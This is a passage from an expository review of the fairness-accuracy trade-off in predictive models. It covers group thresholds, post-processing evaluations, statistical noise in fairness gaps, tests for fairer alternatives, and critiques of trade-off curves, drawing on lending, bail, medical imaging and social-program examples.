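They measured accuracy as precision among the k highest-ranked cases, which is the share of those selected whose label is positive. With k fixed, precision determines the number of errors. If the population has n₊ positives and the program selects T of them, it makes

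(k − T) + (n₊ − T) = k + n₊ − 2T

errors. Each extra positive selected removes two errors, because it also takes the place of a negative.

They measured fairness as the ratio of recall between groups, where recall is the share of a group's positives that the program reaches. A ratio of 1 satisfies equal opportunity. They chose this measure because these programs offer help, so the important mistake is missing someone who needs it.

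To equalize recall, they used a separate score threshold for each group. They selected cases from the top of each group's ranking, keeping estimated recall even across groups, until they had k cases in total. They then retrained the model and selected the same number from each group in a later period, so the results show how well the adjustment carried over to new cases. They repeated this over several periods.

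Without the adjustment, the gaps ranged from 50% higher recall for white people in the Kansas program to a disparity of as much as 250% in the student program. The adjustment greatly reduced them. In every program, average precision differed by at most one percentage point between adjusted and unadjusted models, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Some programs had few periods to compare, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that the adjustment did not affect precision. The size of the differences is more informative. One point of precision is 5 people in the Kansas program and 100 students in San Salvador.

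In an initial test on one period of the Kansas data, the adjustment lowered precision by an average of 0.06 points across all models tried. Every unadjusted model had a significant gap, so choosing the fairest of them would not have been enough. The researchers had to use group thresholds to construct fairer models that were equally accurate.

Rodolfa and colleagues also tried choosing the best model for each group separately. This was no more accurate, and it was less reliable for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Kansas data. They suspect that the method picked models that had done well on this small group by luck. When they resampled the data so that more than 20% of people were Hispanic, the method performed about as well as a single model with group thresholds.

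### Why limited capacity can keep the loss small

Suppose a program can help 500 of 10,000 people, and 600 people in each of two groups, A and B, need help. The 500 people its model selects include 180 of the people in need in A and 120 in B, so overall precision is 60%, and recall is 30% in A and 20% in B. The program then replaces the 60 lowest-ranked people selected from A with the 60 next-ranked people in B. If 52% of the people removed and 48% of those added need help, the program reaches an average of 148.8 people in need in each group. Recall becomes 24.8% in both groups, and overall precision falls only to 59.5%.

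The loss is small in this example for two reasons. With only 500 places, recall is low in both groups, so a ratio of 1.5 is a difference of just 10 percentage points, which moving 60 places removes. Each move also replaces one person near the threshold with another, so the expected loss is only the difference between their chances of needing help. The lender was worse off because demographic parity required it to accept people with a 10% chance of repaying.

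The size of the trade-off also depends on the accuracy measure. The program makes about five more errors, which lowers precision by 0.5 percentage points but lowers accuracy over all 10,000 people by only 0.05 points. Someone who reported plain accuracy would find almost no trade-off in any program this small, however much the fairness rule changed the list.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. They think positives are common on both sides of a high threshold, so small changes are enough to equalize recall. They also think programs with more places might face a larger trade-off. They did not test the mechanism. When they varied the number of places in the Kansas program, precision was essentially the same with and without the adjustment at every size they tried.

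They also expect larger losses where the features predict much less well for one group. If only 23% of the next people in B needed help in the example, the program would have to move 80 places, and precision would fall by 4.6 points instead of half a point.

Separate thresholds for each group are not always an option. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) note in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that people commonly interpret the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding lenders to use different models for different groups. A lender under this restriction would have to look for a single model that is fairer.

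### Eight evaluations of post-processing

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, reports less consistent results from a tool that also sets group thresholds after training. The tool is ThresholdOptimizer, part of the open-source toolkit Fairlearn. Narla applied it in eight evaluations covering areas such as criminal justice, lending and health care, two of which used the same data on law students. In one of these two, demographic parity by race had very different effects on accuracy in three models that predict who will pass the bar exam:

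| Model | Gap in acceptance rates before | Gap after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 32.9 points | 1.0 | 14.8 points |
| Random forest | 33.6 points | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Gradient boosting | 34.2 points | 1.4 | 15.9 |

All three gaps fell by 96% to 97%. Narla presents the random forest as a counterexample to the idea that a large gain in fairness must reduce accuracy. But none of these losses shows how much accuracy was given up for fairness, because the tool also changed the kind of accuracy that the thresholds favor. The original models used the default threshold, which suits plain accuracy. The tool chose thresholds that maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that a model gets right.

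Changing a model's goal can lower its accuracy even without a fairness rule. If 90 of 100 students pass, predicting that everyone passes is 90% accurate but has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Switching to a model that correctly classifies 80% of each class raises balanced accuracy to 80% but lowers accuracy by 10 points. In Narla's data from Lending Club, a consumer lender, the share of borrowers whom gradient boosting predicted would default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, though only 20% defaulted. Narla acknowledges the problem but did not test a model with the new goal and no fairness rule, which would have solved it. Rodolfa and colleagues kept the number of places fixed and judged every model by precision, so their figures come closer to showing the effect of the fairness adjustment alone.

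On COMPAS and on Folktables, a collection of US census data used to predict income, the accuracy loss was 3.5 points or less. Yet the reported gap in acceptance rates between the most and least favoured racial groups widened for four of the six models. This happened because some groups were tiny. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, whose acceptance rates could determine the whole gap. Among groups with at least 30 test cases, the gap narrowed for all six models, but 8 to 20 points remained. The accuracy loss may therefore have been small in part because the models closed only some of the gap.

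Narla also chose the thresholds on the records used to train each model. This works badly for random forests, which fit their training records almost perfectly. On data about Portuguese students' grades, the gap between the sexes under a random forest rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla chose the thresholds on held-out records, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

Across all the evaluations, the tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap was originally over 20 points, and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was originally under 5. It is sensible to check the original gap before intervening, but the four small-gap cases come from only two lending datasets, and in one of those the groups were types of business.

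### Chest X-rays and credit scores

Using a separate threshold for each group can help only with differences that arise at the threshold. If a model ranks one group's cases less accurately than another's, no choice of thresholds can fix that. But a model may rank both groups' cases equally well and still give one group higher scores, so a shared threshold produces more false alarms in that group. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) checked which of these happens in 133 medical imaging models.

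They measured ranking by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it. Two hospitals had recorded patients' race for the chest X-rays, on which 117 of the models detected findings. At both hospitals, none of these models had a significant difference in AUC between race groups. At the shared threshold, however, false positive rates differed significantly between the groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

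These results suggest that a hospital should examine its threshold before it retrains a model. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test a fix, so the results don't show that changing the threshold would preserve accuracy. Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings, so raising a group's threshold to reduce false alarms would cause the model to miss more disease. The results also don't prove that the models rank patients equally well within every race, because in the first hospital a typical test would not have detected a difference in AUC of up to about 8 points.

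In credit, Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The ratio below is a marginalized group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the other applicants, so 1 means parity:

| Model | AUC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
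| Model trained by adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Adversarial debiasing penalizes a model if a second model can predict people's group from its predictions. A lender using the logistic regression could improve both accuracy and fairness by switching to the debiased model. A lender using the neural network would have to give up 2.7 points of AUC to reach the same ratio. As with the property tax assessors, whether there is a trade-off depends on how good the current model is.

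### Gains that come from chance

In a small sample, one model can appear fairer than an equally accurate one by chance. In the example of the credit-history and rent models, each group has only 100 people, so the 12-point gap in acceptance rates has a standard error of about 7 points. The two models might be equally fair on new applicants.

Searching through many models makes this worse. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and measures each model's gap on 500 people from each group. Each measurement has a standard error of about 3 points. If the chance errors were independent, the lowest of the 100 measured gaps would average about 2 points. The lender would think it had nearly removed the gap, but the chosen model's gap on new applicants would still be about 10 points. When models are tested on the same people, much of the chance error is the same for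 all of them, so the real effect is smaller but in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a model on one dataset and measuring its gap on another.

Comparing the best-served group with the worst-served one adds a further distortion, since the measured difference is above zero even when a model works equally well for everyone. Lotfinia and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce a difference of about 4 points in false positive rates at the first hospital, a third of the median difference they observed. Their estimates of the chance difference in false positive rates were typically about twice as large when they accounted for patients who had several X-rays. Treating every image as a separate person therefore makes it easy to mistake noise for unfairness, or a change in noise for an improvement in fairness.

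Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, report a gain that may be partly of this kind. Their training method for detecting skin cancer raised AUC from 0.94 to 0.97 and cut the largest gap in detection rates between six groups, defined by age and sex, from 50 percentage points to 26. Based on the paper's counts of missed cancers, however, the gap shrank less, from about 28 points to 20. The test data also included only 13 cancers in women aged 40 or under and 8 in men of that age, so finding one more cancer among the young men would have halved the remaining gap to 10 points. The evidence that the method improved accuracy is firmer than the evidence that it improved fairness, because it missed 46 of the 379 cancers overall instead of 64.

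Limited data can also change how a model's errors are divided between the groups. Fallah and colleagues show that estimating a model from a finite sample may barely raise its overall loss while increasing one group's error and reducing the other's.

### Testing a deployed model

Auerbach and colleagues offer a formal test of whether an organization could improve on the model it uses. A new model counts as an improvement if it meets three conditions:

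accuracy in A, new ÷ old > 1 + Δ_A

accuracy in B, new ÷ old > 1 + Δ_B

gap between groups, new ÷ old < 1 − Δ_F

The analyst chooses the three margins. Setting them all to zero tests whether any model is fairer and also more accurate for both groups. Margins can also be negative. For example, the analyst can set Δ_A = Δ_B = −0.01 and Δ_F = 0.5 to test whether the organization could more than halve the gap while keeping at least 99% of its accuracy in each group. The gap can be in acceptance rates, error rates or some other outcome.

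The test starts from the assumption that no such model exists within some permitted class, such as linear models or models that select a fixed number of people. It then looks for evidence against this assumption:

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Use one part to find the most promising alternative, by any search method.
3. Use the other part to test the three conditions. The p-value, which measures how easily chance could explain the result, is the largest of the three, so one doubtful condition is enough to fail.
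4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median p-value.
5. Conclude that an improvement exists if the median is below half the usual cut-off, or 2.5% for a test at the 5% level.

Splitting the data lets the analyst search as widely as they like, because the final comparison uses people who played no part in the search. But an analyst who wants to find an improvement could run a single-split test many times and report only the best result. If 14 runs were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level would be 51%. A median over many splits is much harder to manipulate. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the median is safer when the number of splits is large enough, and that seven splits are enough if the p-values are independent.

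They applied the test to the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied. Even using a linear model, they rejected the hypothesis that the algorithm could not be improved. They found that the hospital could make the algorithm much fairer without making it less accurate, but they could not establish that the hospital could make it much more accurate without making it less fair.

A negative result is harder to interpret. The test may miss an improvement because the sample is small or the search was poor, so it can't prove that a disparity is necessary. The test also requires the true outcome for everyone in the data, but a lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a test for less discriminatory alternatives when outcomes are known only for the people selected.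 If the recorded outcomes are biased, as the loan officers' were, a test that measures accuracy against them can reject a model that better predicts who will repay.

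## What trade-off curves show and what they leave out

Testing whether one deployed model could be improved is still uncommon. Researchers more often draw a whole trade-off curve and use its slope to estimate how much accuracy falls as fairness increases. How informative the slope is depends on how they drew the curve.

### How researchers draw a curve

A researcher first fixes a dataset, a family of models, a measure of accuracy and a measure of unfairness, then trains many models that differ only in how strongly training favors fairness. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, describe two common ways to do this. One is the penalty weighted by λ that Berk and colleagues used. The other sets a limit δ on the gap between groups and looks for the classifier h that solves

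maximize accuracy(h) subject to gap(h) ≤ δ

Each value of λ or δ gives one model, plotted as one point on the chart. The researcher then discards the dominated points. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

Suppose a lender trains five models:

| Penalty λ | Gap in acceptance rates | Accuracy | On the curve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 points | 78.0% | No |
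| 1 | 18 points | 79.0% | Yes |
| 2 | 12 points | 78.5% | Yes |
| 3 | 14 points | 77.0% | No |
| 5 | 5 points | 75.0% | Yes |

Across the three remaining points, accuracy falls as the gap narrows. But moving from λ = 0 to λ = 1 made the model both fairer and more accurate, and the chart no longer shows that gain.

A trade-off curve leaves out any model if another is better on fairness or accuracy and no worse on the other. If two remaining models have different fairness gaps, the fairer one must be less accurate, because otherwise the less fair one would have been left out. This is true of any set of models, so even models trained on random labels would produce a curve with this slope, or else a single point. The direction of the slope is therefore no evidence that fairness and accuracy conflict, though its steepness can be informative.

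*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) includes a case where the trade-off curve is a single point. The paper covers models that predict the time until an event, and it measures fairness between pairs of individuals instead of groups. On one dataset, the strongest of 11 penalties was best for both fairness and one measure of predictive performance. With a different performance measure, six of the 11 settings were on the curve for that dataset, so whether there was a trade-off depended on the measure.

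A single curve also can't show the gain from changing something the researcher held fixed. New data, better labels or a richer family of models each produce a new curve, and the gain is visible only if both curves are on the same chart. In the earlier example with rent records, neither curve alone would show that the new data improved both accuracy and fairness.

Sakata and Fukuchi explain that adjusting a finished model for fairness often reduces accuracy more than building fairness into training. Two researchers who use different methods on the same data can therefore report different accuracy losses for the same fairness rule.

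### The case against the trade-off frame

Cooper and Abrams object to treating fairness and accuracy as a trade-off. They illustrate trade-offs with a company that has a fixed amount of steel and can build more cars only by building fewer planes. They doubt that a method suited to allocating steel also suits questions of fair hiring. In their view, this framing hides the possibility that accuracy and fairness might go together.

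Cooper and Abrams's objection is right for a single curve, and discarding dominated points makes the problem worse than they suggest. But a flat stretch of a curve shows that fairness could increase without reducing accuracy. They acknowledge that new data might move the curve up and to the right, which a chart with two curves would show. Their objection is strongest against drawing general conclusions from one curve.

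They also question how the trade-off came to be called "inherent". In their account, most researchers run or cite experiments in which accuracy falls as fairness rises, decide that a trade-off models the problem well, and then accept it as a fact whichever measures are used. Experiments that report only undominated points cannot support that conclusion. The case for a trade-off also rests on two proofs, the subset argument and Zhao and Gordon's bound, but neither implies that an organization must lose accuracy when it makes its current model fairer.

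Another complaint is that researchers usually write about the "cost of fairness", which implies that fairness needs a justification and accuracy does not. Cooper and Abrams think it equally reasonable to talk about the "cost of accuracy". The lender in the first example loses 0.32 points of accuracy for each point by which it narrows the gap in acceptance rates, which also means that each point of accuracy it keeps leaves the gap about 3.1 points wider.

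Cooper and Abrams's most serious criticism is that accuracy usually means agreement with past labels. If those labels record past discrimination, they argue, researchers are putting "fairness in trade-off with unfairness, which is tautological". In *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, Cooper (2020) had already criticized researchers for often assuming that accuracy, unlike fairness, involves no value judgments.

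The experiments with biased labels support the concern, but "tautological" is too strong. The lender in the first example had correct labels, and demographic parity still lowered its accuracy by 8 points. How much of a measured loss of accuracy comes from biased labels has to be worked out case by case. Cooper and Abrams write that, to their knowledge, nobody had explicitly modelled past unfairness to correct for it, but Blum and Stangl had done something close to this in 2019.

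Cooper and Abrams also argue that equality is not always fair. Affirmative action deliberately departs from equal treatment to make up for past disadvantage, but under most fairness measures, any gap between groups counts as unfair. On a curve that uses the absolute gap, a lender that accepts 60% of group B and 50% of group A is as unfair as one that does the reverse.

Rothblum and Yona, who defend weighing fairness against accuracy, see a related problem with measuring unfairness by the absolute gap between groups. Two equally accurate classifiers may favor opposite groups by the same amount. Neither dominates the other, so both can stay on the curve, even though each group could object that an equally accurate alternative would treat it better. Rothblum and Yona therefore measure unfairness in a particular direction.

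Cooper and Abrams recommend that researchers state their value assumptions as openly as their mathematical ones, and vary them to see whether the conclusions change. Both practices would improve most papers that report a curve. Cooper and Abrams also suggest that it may be time to reconsider the trade-off frame altogether, but that would risk losing information that decision-makers need.

### Measured costs in bail decisions

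The bail study by Corbett-Davies and colleagues is a good example of such information. They used records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County and trained a new model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. They then compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants, averaging over 100 random splits of the data. The baseline was the rule that prevents the most violent crime, which detains everyone above a single risk threshold. The table shows what each fairness rule would change:

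| Fairness rule | Share of detainees the baseline would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Every rule detains the same number of people, so for each lower-risk person a rule detains, it releases a higher-risk person. Under demographic parity, this affects about 5 of every 100 defendants.

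The study also reports the baseline's racial disparities, under the heading "The cost of public safety". The single threshold detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the figures are 32% and 14%. A court has to accept some combination of additional crime and unequal detention whether or not anyone measures it. Measuring it at least lets the public see the choice and argue about it.

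The 9% is relative to the crime expected under the baseline. If 10 of every 100 released defendants would commit a violent crime under the baseline, a 9% increase means about 11 would. The baseline is the best rule the researchers could build, so the study does not show that crime would rise by 9% if a county replaced its judges' decisions with a fair algorithm.

Another weakness is that the labels record arrests instead of crimes. If police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, the model underestimates the risk posed by white defendants, and part of the measured trade-off is not real. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this matters less for violent crime, because the racial make-up of people arrested for it is close to what victims report.

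Cooper and Abrams criticize the study for considering only immediate costs and benefits, even though detaining someone might make a later arrest more likely. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out long-term effects and may be a poor guide to them. They also suggest collecting more data, raising the threshold for everyone, or supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. These changes could ease the conflict, but none would appear as a move along their trade-off.

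### Finding wasteful models

A frontier can also show that a model's unfairness is not needed for accuracy. Rothblum and Yona describe two populations in which the same linear classifier makes no mistakes in one group and is wrong about half of the other. In the first population, another linear classifier has equal error rates in both groups and makes fewer mistakes overall. In the second, the only clear alternative with equal error rates makes a huge number of mistakes. The original classifier has the same gap in error rates in both populations, so only comparing it with the alternatives shows that it is indefensible in the first. They add that even when no good alternative exists, the comparison may prompt the designer to collect new features or try other kinds of model.

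They propose ruling out a classifier if an alternative improves fairness enough to justify any loss of accuracy. The designer defines "enough" by choosing γ, the number of units of fairness that one unit of accuracy is worth. The lender could close its 25-point gap by giving up 8 points of accuracy, so a simple version of this rule excludes its original classifier if 25 is greater than 8γ. To keep that classifier, the lender would have to value a point of accuracy at 3.125 or more points of the gap.

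### When greater equality makes both groups worse off

Overall accuracy does not show how errors are divided between groups. Liang and colleagues therefore plot each model's error in group A against its error in group B. One model beats another if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the two errors is no larger, and at least one of these three numbers is smaller. Their frontier consists of the models that no other model beats. It includes the best models for minimizing total error, the worse-off group's error or the gap.

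The shape of this frontier depends on the inputs. Liang and colleagues call inputs group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under the model that is best for it. This can happen when the same fact means different things in different groups. For example, moving house often might be a good sign for high-income borrowers, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign for low-income borrowers, who move because of evictions. With balanced inputs, the frontier runs from the best model for A to the best model for B, and any move along it helps one group and harms the other, so fairness never justifies a change that raises both groups' errors.

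Inputs are group-skewed if one group has the lower error even under the model that is best for the other group. This may happen when the features mean the same thing in both groups but are more reliable in one. When inputs are group-skewed, the frontier also includes a section where the gap between the groups' errors narrows only because both errors rise.

One of their examples shows how bad this can get. Half of each group would repay, and half of each group has a high score. In A, a high score means a 75% chance of repaying and a low score 25%. In B the chances are 67% and 33%. The most accurate rule accepts people with high scores in both groups. If the lender can't see the group, it can narrow the gap only by making its decisions less informative, for example by replacing some of them with coin tosses:

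| Rule | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept high scores | 25% | 33.3% | 8.3 points |
| Toss a coin for half of applicants | 37.5% | 41.7% | 4.2 points |
| Toss a coin for everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| See the group and add errors only in A | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |

If the lender doesn't know which group an applicant belongs to, it can equalize the error rates only by making its decisions worthless for everyone. Knowing the group lets it equalize them while keeping B's error at its minimum. Liang and colleagues prove that whenever a model can use group membership, the worse-off group has its lowest possible error everywhere on the frontier. Equalizing the error rates then harms only the better-off group, though it still doesn't help the worse-off group.

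A regulator that controls only the inputs can face the same choice. In another of their examples, half of each group is positive, and the only available test is right about everyone in A but only 60% of people in B. If an organization uses the test to maximize accuracy, the error rates are 0% in A and 40% in B. Banning the test raises both to 50%. If the organization could not see which group each person belonged to, a regulator that cared only about the gap in error rates would ban the test, even though this harms both groups. If the organization could see group membership, the regulator could instead add noise to the test results for A until both error rates were 40%.

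Liang and colleagues apply this to college admissions. If colleges may consider group identity, every regulator with preferences of this kind does better by limiting how colleges use useful test scores than by banning the scores completely. If colleges may not consider group identity, a regulator that cares enough about equality might prefer the ban.

Many people would reject any policy that makes both groups worse off. Liang and colleagues take no position on such policies, but they cite an experiment on dividing payoffs in which 31% of participants were willing to make everyone worse off for greater equality.

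An ordinary curve can sometimes reveal such a policy. If the horizontal axis is the gap in error rates and B has the higher error, then

error in A = overall error − r · gap

error in B = overall error + (1 − r) · gap

where r is B's share of the population. A reader who knows r can therefore check whether both errors rise. If the axis is the gap in acceptance rates, the curve doesn't contain enough information, so the researcher should report the two error rates separately.

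### Frontiers estimated from limited data

Liang and colleagues assume that the designer knows the population exactly. Fallah and colleagues study what happens when the designer has only a sample and must use one model for both groups. Their main results are for linear regression, where the loss is the squared error of a numerical prediction. The designer chooses a weight λ for group B and tries to minimize

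(1 − λ) · loss in A + λ · loss in B

A model estimated from a sample can't have a lower weighted loss than the best model for the population. But even a small increase in weighted loss can come with large changes in each group's loss. Suppose a model has a single coefficient whose best value is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and each group's loss is the squared distance from its best value. With equal weights, the best compromise is 0.5, which gives both groups a loss of 0.25. If the sample leads to an estimate of 0.6, the average loss rises only to 0.26, but A's loss rises to 0.36 and B's falls to 0.16, even though the designer wanted equal losses.

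Near the best compromise, a small change in the model lowers one group's weighted loss by almost as much as it raises the other's, so the total barely changes. Fallah and colleagues prove that, under some conditions and with large samples, any given group has close to an even chance of a lower loss than the designer intended.

In their simulations, the error was also systematic. When the designer gave one group most of the weight, the estimated model behaved as if the weights were more equal. Even with 30 cases from each group and 15 features, the group whose features varied more had the larger increase in loss. When the features varied equally but one group had 50 cases and the other 30, the increases were about the same. Fallah and colleagues find similar distortions in an extension to logistic regression, a common method for classification.

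They also prove a limit on how far the estimated models' losses can be from their targets along the entire frontier. For large samples, this limit shrinks inversely with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many cases from each group. The limit covers every weight at once, so it still applies if the designer looks at the whole frontier before choosing a weight.

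### What a curve should state

Measuring accuracy against a different set of labels can reverse the result, as it did in the student data. The researcher should therefore say who produced the labels and how they might be wrong.

The test population also affects a trade-off curve. For COMPAS defendants, equalized odds raised or lowered accuracy depending on the groups' shares of that population, so a curve without a stated population could support either conclusion.

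Researchers should also state the baseline, because the loss from a fairness rule depends on whether it is measured against the best available model, as in the bail study, or the model an organization uses now. They should say how the baseline weights the groups, since wrong weights can make a fairness rule look better than it is.

The researcher should also describe the model class, including the features and whether group membership is one of them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how much the choice of features can matter with a hypothetical case in which 20% of both black and white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. The risk tool separates black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but omits the information that would separate white defendants and gives them all 20%. The court therefore detains some black defendants and no white ones.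 A curve based on these scores would exaggerate the accuracy lost by equalizing detention rates, because the court could equalize them only by detaining white defendants at random or by releasing high-risk black defendants. Using the omitted information might avoid much of that loss.

Finally, each point needs a margin of error. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is 1.3 points. The half-point difference between λ = 1 and λ = 2 in the five-model example would then be a difference of five correctly classified people. Keeping only the points with the best measured results also tends to favor models that did well by chance, as when a lender searches among many equally accurate models. The researcher should therefore measure the chosen models again on new data.

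Error margins calculated separately for each point on a trade-off curve do not give the same confidence about the whole curve. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives guarantees for one penalty at a time. These guarantees extend to a grid of penalties if the researcher fixes the grid in advance and adjusts the confidence level for the number of points. For example, 99.75% confidence about each of 20 points is enough for 95% confidence about all of them together. This correction does not directly apply if the researcher uses earlier results to decide which penalties to try next.

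Accounting for margins of error can change the decision to use a feature. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compares how much a feature about mortgages improves a credit score with how much it reduces fairness. After allowing for uncertainty at the 99% level, one can no longer conclude from the data that the improvement outweighs the loss of fairness.
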